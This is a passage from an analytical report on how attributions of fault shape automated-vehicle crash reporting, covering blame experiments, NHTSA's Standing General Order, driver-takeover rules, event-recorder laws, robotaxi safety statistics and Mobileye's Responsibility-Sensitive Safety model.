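Other experiments seem to show the reverse. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave 198 people six stories about crashes in which a single driver, human or machine, made a mistake. Participants blamed the machines more, although the type of driver explained only about 3 percent of the variation in their ratings. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites a study in which people judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than an equally severe one caused by a human, and thought the victims deserved more compensation.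 *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews another study, in which people held manufacturers and the government more responsible when the car was autonomous. Marchant (2020), a law professor, expects jurors to be particularly harsh on automated vehicles and to award larger punitive damages, though this is a legal argument, not an experiment.

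Franklin and colleagues compared a machine's crash with a human's crash, whereas Awad and Levine compared the human and the machine in the same crash, so their results mostly answer different questions. Someone can hold a driverless car to a higher standard than a human driver and still think that a person behind the wheel should have stepped in. The results still conflict somewhat, because a human driving alone and a machine driving alone received almost identical ratings in the table above.

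The human's duties also seem to matter. Participants put most of the responsibility on a driver who had to supervise a partially automated car, but considered the manufacturer more liable when the car was fully autonomous. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) studied wrong decisions by an AI system and found that blame depended on each party's perceived obligation and capacity to prevent the harm. Beckers and colleagues, however, found that capacity had hardly any effect. A clear duty to supervise may have outweighed capacity in their stories, but nobody has shown this directly.

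Blame also depends on how people see the machine. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI system more when they perceive it as having a mind. In experiments by Longin and colleagues, participants divided responsibility between a driver and a warning system if the system used AI, but not if it was purely mechanical, even though they regarded both kinds of system as tools. They also gave the AI system more credit when an accident was prevented than blame when one happened.

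The experiments provide the least evidence about counterparties. Meier, Wylie and Laham write in *Who's to Blame?* that earlier research covered machines acting alone or under human supervision, and that little is known about cases in which a human and a machine contribute to the harm independently. A collision between a driverless taxi and the motorist behind it is such a case, so Elish's suggestion about Google's rear-end collisions is still mostly a hypothesis.

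All these experiments measure the blame that onlookers assign after reading a short scenario. Jurors, by contrast, hear witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and have to agree with one another, and claims handlers settle many small cases without a jury. None of the experiments measures what a developer records, keeps or investigates. The attitudes they measure would affect safety data only if they changed what the company expects to pay and that expectation changed what its staff do with the logs.

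### How long a driver gets to take over

Whether it is fair to blame the driver depends largely on how much time the driver had to respond. Beckers and colleagues explain that people who supervise a machine for long periods lose track of what is happening around them and need time to catch up before they can respond properly. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* puts the delay between a visible problem and the start of a response at a fraction of a second in the best case and tens of seconds in complex situations that require thought. If a driver needs five seconds and the system disengages two seconds before impact, the driver cannot prevent the crash by taking over. A person who had been driving all along might have seen the danger earlier.

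Law professor William Widen and Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, have proposed rules that account for this delay. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), they divide driving into four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. They treat the software as a "computer driver" that must be as careful as a reasonable human. If it is not, the manufacturer is liable for negligence, much as a human driver would be.

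Koopman sets out the handover rule in AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*. While the computer is steering, it has the duty of care. If it requests a takeover, or the human ignores warnings from the system that monitors the driver's attention, the human gets ten seconds to regain control before the duty passes back. Koopman and Widen, in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, add that a court could not find the human contributorily negligent during that period. For example, if a car requested a takeover four seconds before a crash, its manufacturer could not blame the driver for reacting too slowly.

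*A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) gives two further rules for when a human is supervising the computer. The car needs effective driver monitoring, and the human must intervene when it is reasonable to expect that they would know to do so. The same problem could arise under the second rule, because a jury would have to decide what the driver should have noticed, and the participants in Beckers's experiment made little allowance for how able the driver was to respond.

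The ten-second limit is also open to dispute. It matches the grace period in a European standard for automated lane keeping, but Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, themselves question whether a reasonable driver could always take over in that time. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 950 feet in ten seconds. A driver who has been told it is fine to look away may need longer to understand a complicated scene, and under a fixed limit would become responsible before being ready. A longer limit would protect the driver more, but the software would have to keep the car safe for longer after it signals the driver to take over.

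Some lawyers doubt that new rules are necessary. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, argues that existing product liability law offers a way to share responsibility, because carmakers have used marketing to persuade drivers to trust their automation. Koopman answers that product liability is a poor fit for everyday accidents and that ordinary negligence would disrupt the legal system less. Under negligence, for instance, a person injured when a computer runs a red light would not have to prove a defect in its design.

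Any time limit also depends on records of when the computer signaled for help, whether it warned the driver and what the driver did next. The best evidence is usually in the manufacturer's logs, so if the driver has to prove the timing, a missing log helps the manufacturer. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, submitted to Congress, Koopman (2023) recommended that companies report serious crashes regardless of fault, along with hard braking and an analysis of whether the car braked for no reason. He also recommended requiring them to collect data whenever the computer had been driving at any point in the 30 seconds before such an event. That would cover the whole ten-second handover and some of the driving before it.

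## What crash reporting rules ask for, and where fault enters them

NHTSA's early warning regulations, which long predate any requirement to report data on automated driving, require American carmakers to report a death only if a third party has made a claim or alleged a defect. This condition is a claim trigger, as distinct from an event trigger, which requires a report when an event such as a crash occurs, whether or not anyone complains.

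The difference matters most when everyone agrees the driver was at fault. Suppose a car with Level 2 driver assistance hits a parked lorry at night and the driver dies. The police conclude she was not watching the road, and her family accepts this. Nobody writes to the manufacturer, so the death stays out of the early warning data, even if the software never detected the lorry. It is unclear how often this happens, but relatives who judge the crash as participants in Beckers's experiment did would blame the driver and have no reason to allege a defect.

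NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) gives further reasons why the agency could not rely on this system for automated driving. The early warning reports do not identify which vehicles had an ADS or Level 2 assistance. Companies file them quarterly, too late for the agency to identify crashes that need prompt investigation. Small manufacturers do not have to report injuries, and companies that operate driverless cars but do not make them do not have to report anything.

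### What the Standing General Order requires

NHTSA added an event trigger for automated vehicles in June 2021 with *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced that order in August, and the agency amended it again in 2023 and in April 2025. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts until April 2028. It names 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

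The order covers crashes on public roads in which the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) explains that, since the 2023 amendment, an attempt to hand control to the system within that period also counts, even if the system rejects it. A driver might press the button, fail to notice that the system has declined, and let the car drift off the road because they believe it is steering itself. Although no automation was controlling the car, the crash could still reveal a confusing design.

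The order defines a "crash" as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A company's vehicle can be involved without touching anything if it contributes, or allegedly contributes, to another vehicle's impact by braking, steering or accelerating. NHTSA calls the definition "both broad and objective" and wants to spare companies subjective decisions about what counts.

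The definition mostly avoids questions of fault, because a vehicle can contribute to a crash without its maker having done anything wrong. But applying it still takes some judgement. If a robotaxi brakes and the two cars behind hit each other but not the robotaxi, the company has to decide whether the braking contributed. Staff who think the last driver in the line caused the crash may honestly conclude that they have nothing to report, unless somebody accuses the robotaxi of contributing.

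The duty to report starts with notice, meaning information from any source that an incident happened or that someone alleges it did. A newspaper article, a customer's phone call, a lawsuit or a signal from the vehicle is enough. A company may not wait until it has verified the facts, because NHTSA says it wants reports while the evidence is still fresh. The company therefore cannot wait for its lawyers or an insurer to settle who was to blame.

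Companies must report serious crashes within five calendar days. A crash qualifies if someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, if an airbag inflates, or if a vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For an ADS, it also qualifies if a vehicle has to be towed away. The injured person can be anyone involved in the crash, and the airbag or towed vehicle can be any party's. Until 2025 companies had one day to report deaths, hospital treatment and crashes involving vulnerable road users. NHTSA relaxed the deadline because companies had to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often didn't follow up until several days later.

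Companies report less serious crashes monthly, by the fifteenth of the month after they learn of them. This monthly report applies only to ADS and covers crashes with property damage that the company reasonably expects to exceed $1,000, as well as some with less damage.

The robotaxi from the first section that braked for steam shows how little this track requires. It suffered $6,000 of damage and nobody was hurt, so if the collision happened on 3 March, the company would have to report it by 15 April. The company would have deleted the camera images six weeks before that deadline. The order does not oblige it to keep them or to find out why the taxi braked. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* confirms that a company must pass on new information about a crash it has reported but need not take "additional affirmative actions to gather further details". The duty to pass on new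 information applies only to crashes on the five-day track, so if an engineer discovered the mistake about the steam in May, the order's provision on updates would not require the company to add it to the monthly report. A separate federal law would still require the company to notify NHTSA if it concluded that the software had a safety defect.

### Striking and being struck

Neither track requires a company to say who was at fault, but ideas about responsibility still affect which crashes the order covers. For example, the order treats systems that need an attentive driver differently from those that do not. If nobody is hurt and no airbag inflates, a crash involving an ADS is reportable when a vehicle needs towing or the damage exceeds $1,000, but a crash involving Level 2 assistance is not reportable, however much damage it causes. Until June 2025, Level 2 crashes were also reportable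 if a vehicle needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the removal of this requirement and argued that the agency should have been strengthening the programme.

The other distinction is whether the automated vehicle hit something or was hit. If an ADS crash causes damage of $1,000 or less, companies must report it only if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. They don't have to report it if another vehicle struck the automated one. This is a fault filter, meaning a condition that keeps incidents out of a dataset according to who seems to have caused them. The filter is new, since earlier versions of the order required companies to report every ADS crash.

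The table applies the order to five hypothetical crashes. In each one, the system was engaged and the company has notice of the crash. Unless noted in the table, nobody went to hospital and no airbag inflated.

| What happened | If the car has an ADS | If the car has Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes for steam at 30 miles an hour and another car hits it from behind. Damage: $800 | Not reportable | Not reportable |
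| The same crash. Damage: $6,000 | Monthly report | Not reportable |
| The car scrapes a parked car at walking pace. Damage: $300 | Monthly report | Not reportable |
| The car brakes for steam, another car hits it from behind, and a truck tows the other car away | Report within five days | Not reportable |
| The car stops suddenly in its lane, and a van swerves around it and hits a cyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |

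The order therefore includes a $300 scrape in a car park's exit lane but can leave out a car that brakes hard for no reason in moving traffic. An engineer would probably learn more from the braking, and NHTSA investigated Zoox over needless braking.

NHTSA says it meant the filter to remove many incidents in which the automated vehicle "was stationary and was struck by another vehicle". But the order does not require the vehicle to have been stationary, so the filter also removes incidents in which it was travelling at 30 miles an hour a moment earlier. The agency could have limited the exclusion to stationary vehicles without collecting new information, because the report form already has a field for what the vehicle was doing before the crash.

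The $1,000 limit keeps this filter small, because cars with automated driving carry sensors and even a minor collision can cost more than that to repair. Rear-end collisions above a very low speed will usually exceed the limit, so the filter probably removes mostly light taps. The exclusion of Level 2 damage is much wider because it applies however high the repair bill is. It also removes data on the cars whose drivers people are most inclined to blame, according to the experiments.

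NHTSA justifies applying stricter rules to ADS than to Level 2 systems by pointing out that an ADS does all the driving. Besides responsibility, it has to consider what manufacturers can know about crashes. Robotaxis belong to fleets whose operators monitor them closely, but most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and NHTSA warns that a manufacturer may not hear about a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Even if fault didn't matter, requiring reports of every minor Level 2 crash would produce a large and patchy dataset.

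### The dispute over whether an attentive driver makes reporting unnecessary

In March 2026 NHTSA invited comments on continuing to collect these reports for another three years. Most of the fourteen comments it received supported the extension but asked for changes. In May the agency decided to keep the order as it was.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most companies that make cars for the US market, asked NHTSA to end the reporting of Level 2 crashes. In its view, no system "that requires the driver to maintain attention and remain in control" should be subject to mandatory reporting. Data collection would then depend directly on fault attribution. Because the driver is responsible for watching the road, the manufacturer would not have to report crashes in which the driver and the system both failed.

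The Alliance's practical argument is stronger. It objects that NHTSA measures the burden by counting only the reports companies file. A company has to check every crash it hears about to find out whether the order applies, early information is often ambiguous, and most of this checking never results in a report. By the Alliance's figures, Level 2 systems were in about a quarter of new models in 2021 and available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year. Manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices under the early warning rules in the years 2018 to 2022.

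NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours and that the whole programme takes 19,208 hours a year, roughly the work of ten full-time employees across the industry. In response to complaints about the estimate, NHTSA points out that many reports are straightforward and that companies have gained experience. Neither point really answers the objection that companies also spend time checking crashes they then do not report. The true burden is probably higher than the official figure, although the Alliance does not offer its own estimate.

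The proposed replacement for Level 2 reports is less convincing. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that NHTSA would still receive early warning reports and complaints from vehicle owners. But both depend on somebody suspecting the vehicle. The family in the example above would not have complained to the agency, and NHTSA had previously found early warning reports inadequate. NHTSA kept the requirement for Level 2 reports, replying that they had already informed many investigations.

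The Alliance also wanted to drop all ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. This would at least remove the fault filter, because neither the $300 scrape nor the light rear-end collision would be reported.

### Five seconds or thirty

The engagement window sets how long after a handover a crash still counts as involving the system. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation proposed cutting it from 30 seconds to five, to match UN Regulation 171, a driver assistance standard that European countries apply. NHTSA answered that 30 seconds allows for the time a handover takes and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car is in control. Changing the window would also make new reports harder to compare with older ones. The agency left the question open for a later rule and asked for more research.

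Suppose the software disengages eight seconds before a crash and the driver, who has been looking elsewhere, doesn't regain control in time. The ten-second rule that Koopman and Widen propose would still give the manufacturer the duty of care at impact, but a five-second reporting window would not require it to report the crash. A thirty-second window is somewhat arbitrary and will bring in some crashes that the system did nothing to cause, but NHTSA can discard those after reading the reports. A shorter window could keep the agency from learning about crashes like this one.

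The European standard also fits poorly with the Alliance's other request, which is to exempt driver assistance systems from reporting in the United States. The standard covers driver assistance, and the passage the Alliance quotes requires manufacturers to notify the authorities of "any safety-critical occurrence" they become aware of that happened while the system was on or within five seconds afterwards. The Dutch regulator used the same standard in April 2026 to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which needs an attentive driver.

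### Reporting only what the company happens to know

Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, supported the order but called its reliance on notice "a significant weakness". A manufacturer that does not collect crash data from its cars has fewer crashes to report, yet many of these manufacturers use telematics to develop and monitor their systems. The nonprofit noted that Ford learned of two fatal crashes only weeks after they happened. Consumer Reports proposed that any company technically able to receive data or monitor its vehicles should have a duty to identify and report crashes.

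NHTSA replied that notice can come from any source, not only telematics. That is correct, but some crashes may have no other source. A driver whose airbag inflated may call the insurer and never mention that the car was steering. The agency says it also checks police reports, news reports and complaints for missing crashes, but these checks are more likely to find a fatal crash than one that ended with an inflated airbag and a sore neck. In August 2025 it opened an inquiry, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), into whether reporting had complied with the order.

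The notice rule creates an incentive much like the one in Shavell's model. A company must report a crash only if it knows about it, and reporting takes time, carries daily penalties if late, and adds to the company's public total. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with advanced telematics may report more crashes than one with limited data because it hears about more of them. The agency also does not collect mileage or fleet sizes, so readers cannot turn the totals into rates. The rule does nothing to discourage carmakers from limiting their telematics, but nobody has shown that one did so to avoid reporting, and wireless data also costs money to transmit and store.

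A duty based on technical ability would require a regulator to decide how much data is enough, since almost any connected car could send more than it does. Owners may also object to a manufacturer monitoring every trip. A narrower duty could require a Level 2 car to send a short message whenever an airbag inflates within 30 seconds of the system's use. The Alliance itself says airbag deployment is the reporting criterion that crashes most often meet.

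### What the public can read

A company may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative (the written account of the crash). In the narrative, the company must put brackets around the words it considers confidential. NHTSA asks for requests to be "narrowly tailored", but it withholds the bracketed text until its chief counsel decides on the request.

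These parts reveal the most about why a system behaved as it did. The other fields cover details such as the damage, the road surface and the vehicle's movement before the crash. A company that knows its software mistook steam for an obstacle would naturally explain that in the narrative.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025 that illustrate the problem. In Florida, a Tesla stopped in a live motorway lane one evening, and a lorry knocked it into a second lorry. Later that month, another Tesla stopped on a motorway in Arizona at about three in the morning, and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports confirmed that a driver assistance system had been engaged and that each car was stationary, but the company had all three confidential fields blacked out.

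A reader who assigns fault by who struck whom would blame the truck drivers, but the public reports don't explain why the cars had stopped. The system may have stopped a car because it misread the road or because the driver had become unresponsive, which are very different problems. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) raised similar concerns about redacted records.

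Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA responded that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, even to state governments, and that it would keep reviewing what companies mark as confidential. NHTSA receives the unredacted text and can demand more information, so redaction mainly affects others who might notice what the agency overlooks, such as outside researchers, competitors with a similar flaw, and the driver of the truck.

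### Stationary cars and minor collisions

Some commenters wanted the definition of a crash to reflect what a manufacturer can control. Marsh (2026), in *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, wrote on behalf of the company Robo Shepherd that the definition includes many events that manufacturers cannot influence, such as those involving a stationary vehicle. A crash in which someone drives into a parked robotaxi does provide little information about the robotaxi's software.

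NHTSA kept the definition and acknowledged that "automated technology can contribute to incidents even when the subject vehicle is stationary". A car can stop where nobody expects it to, as the two Teslas did. This concession weakens the case for the agency's filter, which it justified by referring to stationary vehicles. NHTSA defends the filter by saying that crashes with injuries or inflated airbags remain reportable, and that after reviewing thousands of reports it considers minor collisions less likely to provide useful information.

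NHTSA can judge well which reports have helped its investigators. However, investigators tend to start with serious crashes, so reports of minor ones have had less chance to prove useful. The agency also relies on complaints to make up for missing crash reports, but a driver who runs into a robotaxi has a motive to complain and usually cannot know why it stopped.

The order does not cover near misses. NHTSA declined to add them because reporting them would increase the burden on companies. As a result, the federal data will not include events such as a taxi braking for steam on an empty street.

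### How many reports, and for how long

NHTSA expects 9,574 submissions a year, including 3,704 initial reports of Level 2 crashes from 43 companies and 5,425 of ADS crashes from 67 companies. The rest are updates. The agency expects more reports about driverless cars and prototypes than about Level 2 systems, which are available in half of new vehicles. But nearly half of the ADS reports (2,615) would come through the monthly track, which does not exist for Level 2. Comparing the two totals would therefore reveal little about which technology crashes more.

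The Level 2 estimate may be too low. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. At that rate, Tesla would report 2,832 crashes a year, about three quarters of what NHTSA expects from all 43 companies. July was a record, so this overstates Tesla's yearly total, but it still supports the Alliance's complaint that the agency underestimates the number of reports. Tesla's count may also be high because the company receives so much data from its cars.

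These reporting requirements come from an order that expires in 2028 unless NHTSA renews it. The agency plans to replace the order with a permanent regulation (RIN 2127-AM63). The Alliance also prefers a regulation, because the agency would have to propose it publicly and consider objections. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a law firm's alert from when the order was still due to expire in April 2026, announced a proposal for that November. In May 2026 NHTSA was still planning the proposal, and it appears not to have published one by early December. A formal proposal would reopen debate over the 30-second window and could also reopen debate over how to treat vehicles that others run into.

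### Takeovers and control logs

California has required companies that test automated vehicles with safety drivers in the state to report each year how often the automation was switched off because it failed or because safety required the driver to take over. These disengagement reports do not depend on a crash, so they can include near misses that the federal order does not cover. But the company decides whether safety required a takeover. Companies have made this judgment differently and tested on roads of varying difficulty, so their totals are hard to compare. A company that worries about its total also has a reason to have its drivers take over less readily.

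In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the annual count with more frequent reports on hard braking, stuck vehicles and failures of the driving system. Hard braking is easier to define consistently than a necessary takeover, because a regulator can set a deceleration threshold. Under such a rule, the robotaxi that brakes for steam could appear in the data even with no car behind it.

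Other rules require vehicles to carry a recorder that logs whether the driver or the system was in control. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 automated lane keeping, the recorder stores the time when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. It also stores a broad reason for each takeover request, such as an unplanned event or a system failure. Since 2017, German law has similarly required a car with such a system to store its position and the time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system requests a takeover or the system has a technical fault.

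Such logs help assign responsibility. For example, they can prove that a car asked its driver to take over only four seconds before a crash. This evidence can protect a driver from becoming a moral crumple zone, or a manufacturer from a driver who falsely claims that the car was in control.

An engineer would learn much less from the log about why the system failed. It may list an "unplanned event" without showing what the software detected or why its request for help came so late. If a Level 3 car made an emergency stop for steam and another car ran into it, the recorder would show that the system was on, that it started an emergency manoeuvre and that a collision followed, just as it would if the car had stopped for a child.

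Germany requires more data from vehicles that drive without anyone ready to take over. Under a 2021 law, the owner must store data after accidents, near misses, unplanned swerves and disruptions to normal operation, without first deciding who was at fault. The data include speed, acceleration, weather conditions and the status of the software, but not camera images or the software's object detections.

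## Crash statistics that count only what the AI was blamed for

Researchers measuring a robotaxi fleet's safety can count every crash it was involved in, or only those its cars seem to have caused. The second method also filters crashes by fault, but does so after the reports have come in. There is a reasonable case for it, because even a very careful driver sometimes gets hit.

### Why raw counts mislead

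In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' accounts of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. The automated vehicle was stationary just before 429 of the crashes and was the striking vehicle in only 68. The researchers judged it to be the main contributor, or possibly the main contributor, in only 77.

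Raw crash counts also rise as the fleet grows. Driverless Waymo cars had one crash serious enough for a police report in 2021 and 47 in 2024, but they drove about 120 times as far in 2024.

Many of the incidents are also trivial. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company's early account of 6.1 million miles of driving, included contacts between vehicles at under 2 miles an hour and a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. Human drivers rarely report such incidents. Towing can also be a misleading sign of severity. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which only the other party's was, although the automated vehicle is usually the one that gets hit. Operators tow a robotaxi that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

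### What insurance claims measure

Insurers already sort crashes by fault. A third-party liability claim comes from someone who holds the insured car responsible for an injury or for damage to their property. Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re used these claims to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers.

The first study covered 3.8 million miles. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Waymo's driverless cars had no injuries and 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 claims for privately owned cars in the same zip codes. Waymo's rate represents only about three claims, so chance could have changed it considerably. The later study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*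 (2026) reports that this study found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of new cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

One criticism of the first study is that Swiss Re had to estimate how far the insured human drivers had driven. The gap between their claim rate and Waymo's is too large for this to matter much. If those drivers had driven a quarter more miles than Swiss Re assumed, their rate would fall to 2.61 claims per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 70 percent lower.

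Claims data have an advantage over a company's own judgement of fault, because the other party, who has money at stake, decides whether to make a claim. The human drivers' figures also come from liability claims, so the comparison uses the same criterion for both. Claims data are a good measure of how often a fleet harms people who then hold it responsible.

Counting only the crashes an AI was blamed for is a poor way to find faults in its software. The collision behind the robotaxi that braked for steam would not have counted against the company, because nobody made a claim against the company. A fleet could brake for steam every day and keep an excellent claims record, as long as the drivers behind accepted the blame.

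### Counting crashes whoever caused them

Teoh and colleagues selected crashes by severity, not by fault. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, and they kept the 159 where the answer was yes or maybe. They could compute rates only for Waymo because no other major robotaxi operator voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage (Axios, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026).

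Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues put this rate 68 percent below the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's own 2025 study of 56.7 million miles also found large reductions, with the largest in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's good record therefore does not depend on leaving out crashes that other drivers caused.

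The advantage is less clear for rear-end collisions in which the Waymo was in front. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often per mile than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 40 percent less often. The second figure is based on 13 crashes, and its margin of error runs from 65 percent fewer to 3 percent more. A count limited to crashes in which the Waymo struck another vehicle would have included two of the 15 rear-end collisions.

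If Waymo's cars often braked hard for no reason, other drivers would probably hit them more often than they hit human-driven cars. The data show no sign of this, which is reassuring about the fleet as a whole. But the cars could still have a braking flaw that occurs too rarely to noticeably change the fleet's average.

An automated vehicle can also contribute to a crash without striking the other vehicle. Among the 53 rear-end crashes in the IIHS data that were serious enough to keep, the automated vehicle struck the other in three, but the researchers judged that it was, or might have been, the main contributor in seven. So in at least four crashes they thought the automated vehicle might be mainly responsible even though it was the one hit, and a filter based on who struck whom would have removed those crashes.

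The severity filter removes even more of these cases. It excludes 54 of the 77 crashes in which the automated vehicle was or may have been the main contributor, because they were too minor. This allows a fair comparison with human drivers, who also seldom report minor crashes, but an engineer looking for faults would want those crashes included.

Researchers who sort crashes by role also depend on what the companies write. Jang had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the companies' narratives and decide which vehicle struck the other, with instructions to consider only how the vehicles made contact and to ignore fault. In 26 crashes, the report's separate field for the area of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other. The model classified only seven of these the same way. Jang attributes the discrepancy to how operators describe their crashes, and used the contact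 field for the main analysis. IIHS researchers also had to rely on these narratives, nearly all of which contained redactions, to judge who contributed most to each crash.

Jang's main comparison uses the share of a fleet's crashes that are of each type, which doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every operator. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes between human drivers, there is one striking car for every struck car. Among the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless vehicles, Jang found about 12 striking vehicles for every 100 struck. The ratio was similar without Waymo, but there were so few crashes that it could have been anywhere from 0 to 45 per 100.

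This ratio uses how often vehicles are hit to measure how much they are on the road, so if abrupt braking causes more cars to hit a fleet from behind, the fleet will look better. Jang checked whether automated vehicles were unusually likely to be stationary when another vehicle ran into them and found that they were not. But a car is stationary whether it stopped for a red light or for steam, so the check cannot rule out needless braking.

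| What researchers count | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Liability claims per mile | How often people hold the fleet responsible for harm | Faults behind crashes that other drivers' insurers pay for |
| All police-reportable crashes per mile | How often the fleet is in a crash, including when others hit it | Faults that cause only minor crashes, and fleets with no published mileage |
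| The share of crashes of each type | How a fleet's crashes differ from those of human drivers | Whether the fleet crashes more or less often |
| Hard braking, with or without a crash | Behaviour that could cause a crash | Whether the braking was justified, and faults that don't involve braking |

### A formal definition of blame

Some engineers want to build the rules of blame into the car. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver assistance technology company, proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They accept that no car can avoid every accident, but aim to prove that theirs will never cause one. They argue that test driving can't show this. To demonstrate a fatality rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers, a fleet would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start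 again whenever the planning software changed.

The model turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into equations. Its five rules include not hitting someone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. Each rule defines when a situation is dangerous and how each driver must respond. A driver who does not respond that way is responsible for any accident that follows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everybody followed the rules, there would be no collisions.

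For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B.

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond and might accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

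Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, or about 34 miles an hour. The follower takes one second to respond, accelerates at 3 m/s² during that second and then brakes at 4 m/s². The leader brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time the follower covers 15 + 1.5 = 16.5 metres and reaches 18 metres per second, then needs another 40.5 metres to stop. The leader stops in 14.1 metres. The safe distance is therefore 16.5 + 40.5 − 14.1, or about 42.9 metres.

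Many people drive closer than that. A two-second gap at this speed is 30 metres. Suppose a driver follows a robotaxi at 20 metres and the robotaxi brakes at 8 m/s² because of steam. The driver holds a steady speed for one second before reacting, then brakes at 5 m/s². They need 37.5 metres to stop but have only 34.1, so the cars collide. Under the model, the driver is responsible because they should have dropped back before the robotaxi braked.

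The robotaxi has met the basic requirement for the car in front, which is to brake no harder than 8 m/s², whether or not there is anything to brake for. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should help to set this limit. If it were 6 m/s², the robotaxi would have broken the rule as well.

Another of the five rules makes the answer less certain, because it requires a driver to avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another, even if somebody else created the danger. On a literal reading, a robotaxi on an empty street should have eased off the brakes when the car behind came too close, so it might share the responsibility. But its software had detected an obstacle and would have classified braking as necessary. Someone would have to examine the sensor data afterwards to discover that the street was empty.

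Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that braking hard at high speed for no reason may be dangerous when another car is behind. A car might brake this way if its sensing system mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one, an error they call a "safety-critic ghost." They want such errors, together with failures to notice real dangers, to occur less than once in a billion hours of driving.

Their solution is to use three separate sensing systems and treat a situation as dangerous only if at least two of them detect danger. Particles in the air can cause errors in a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but a camera and a radar could override it. If each system made each kind of error once in 100,000 hours and their errors were independent, the combined system would make fewer than one error in a billion hours. A developer has to check whether the errors are independent.

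A company could use this model to design safer cars and still misuse it when sorting crashes. If its staff investigated only the collisions in which its own car was at fault under the basic braking rule, they could discard the ones that reveal ghosts. The model's creators developed it to constrain how a car drives and do not propose using it to decide which crashes to study.

### Cruise cars that other drivers hit

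NHTSA's investigation of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows what can happen in such crashes. The agency opened it on 12 December 2022 after reviewing reports filed under the Standing General Order. In three of the reported crashes, a Cruise vehicle braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind, and the other road user then hit it. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) adds that a safety driver was aboard each time. In October 2023, NHTSA asked about two more crashes. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the vehicles in these crashes had braked "with no stated obstacles ahead".

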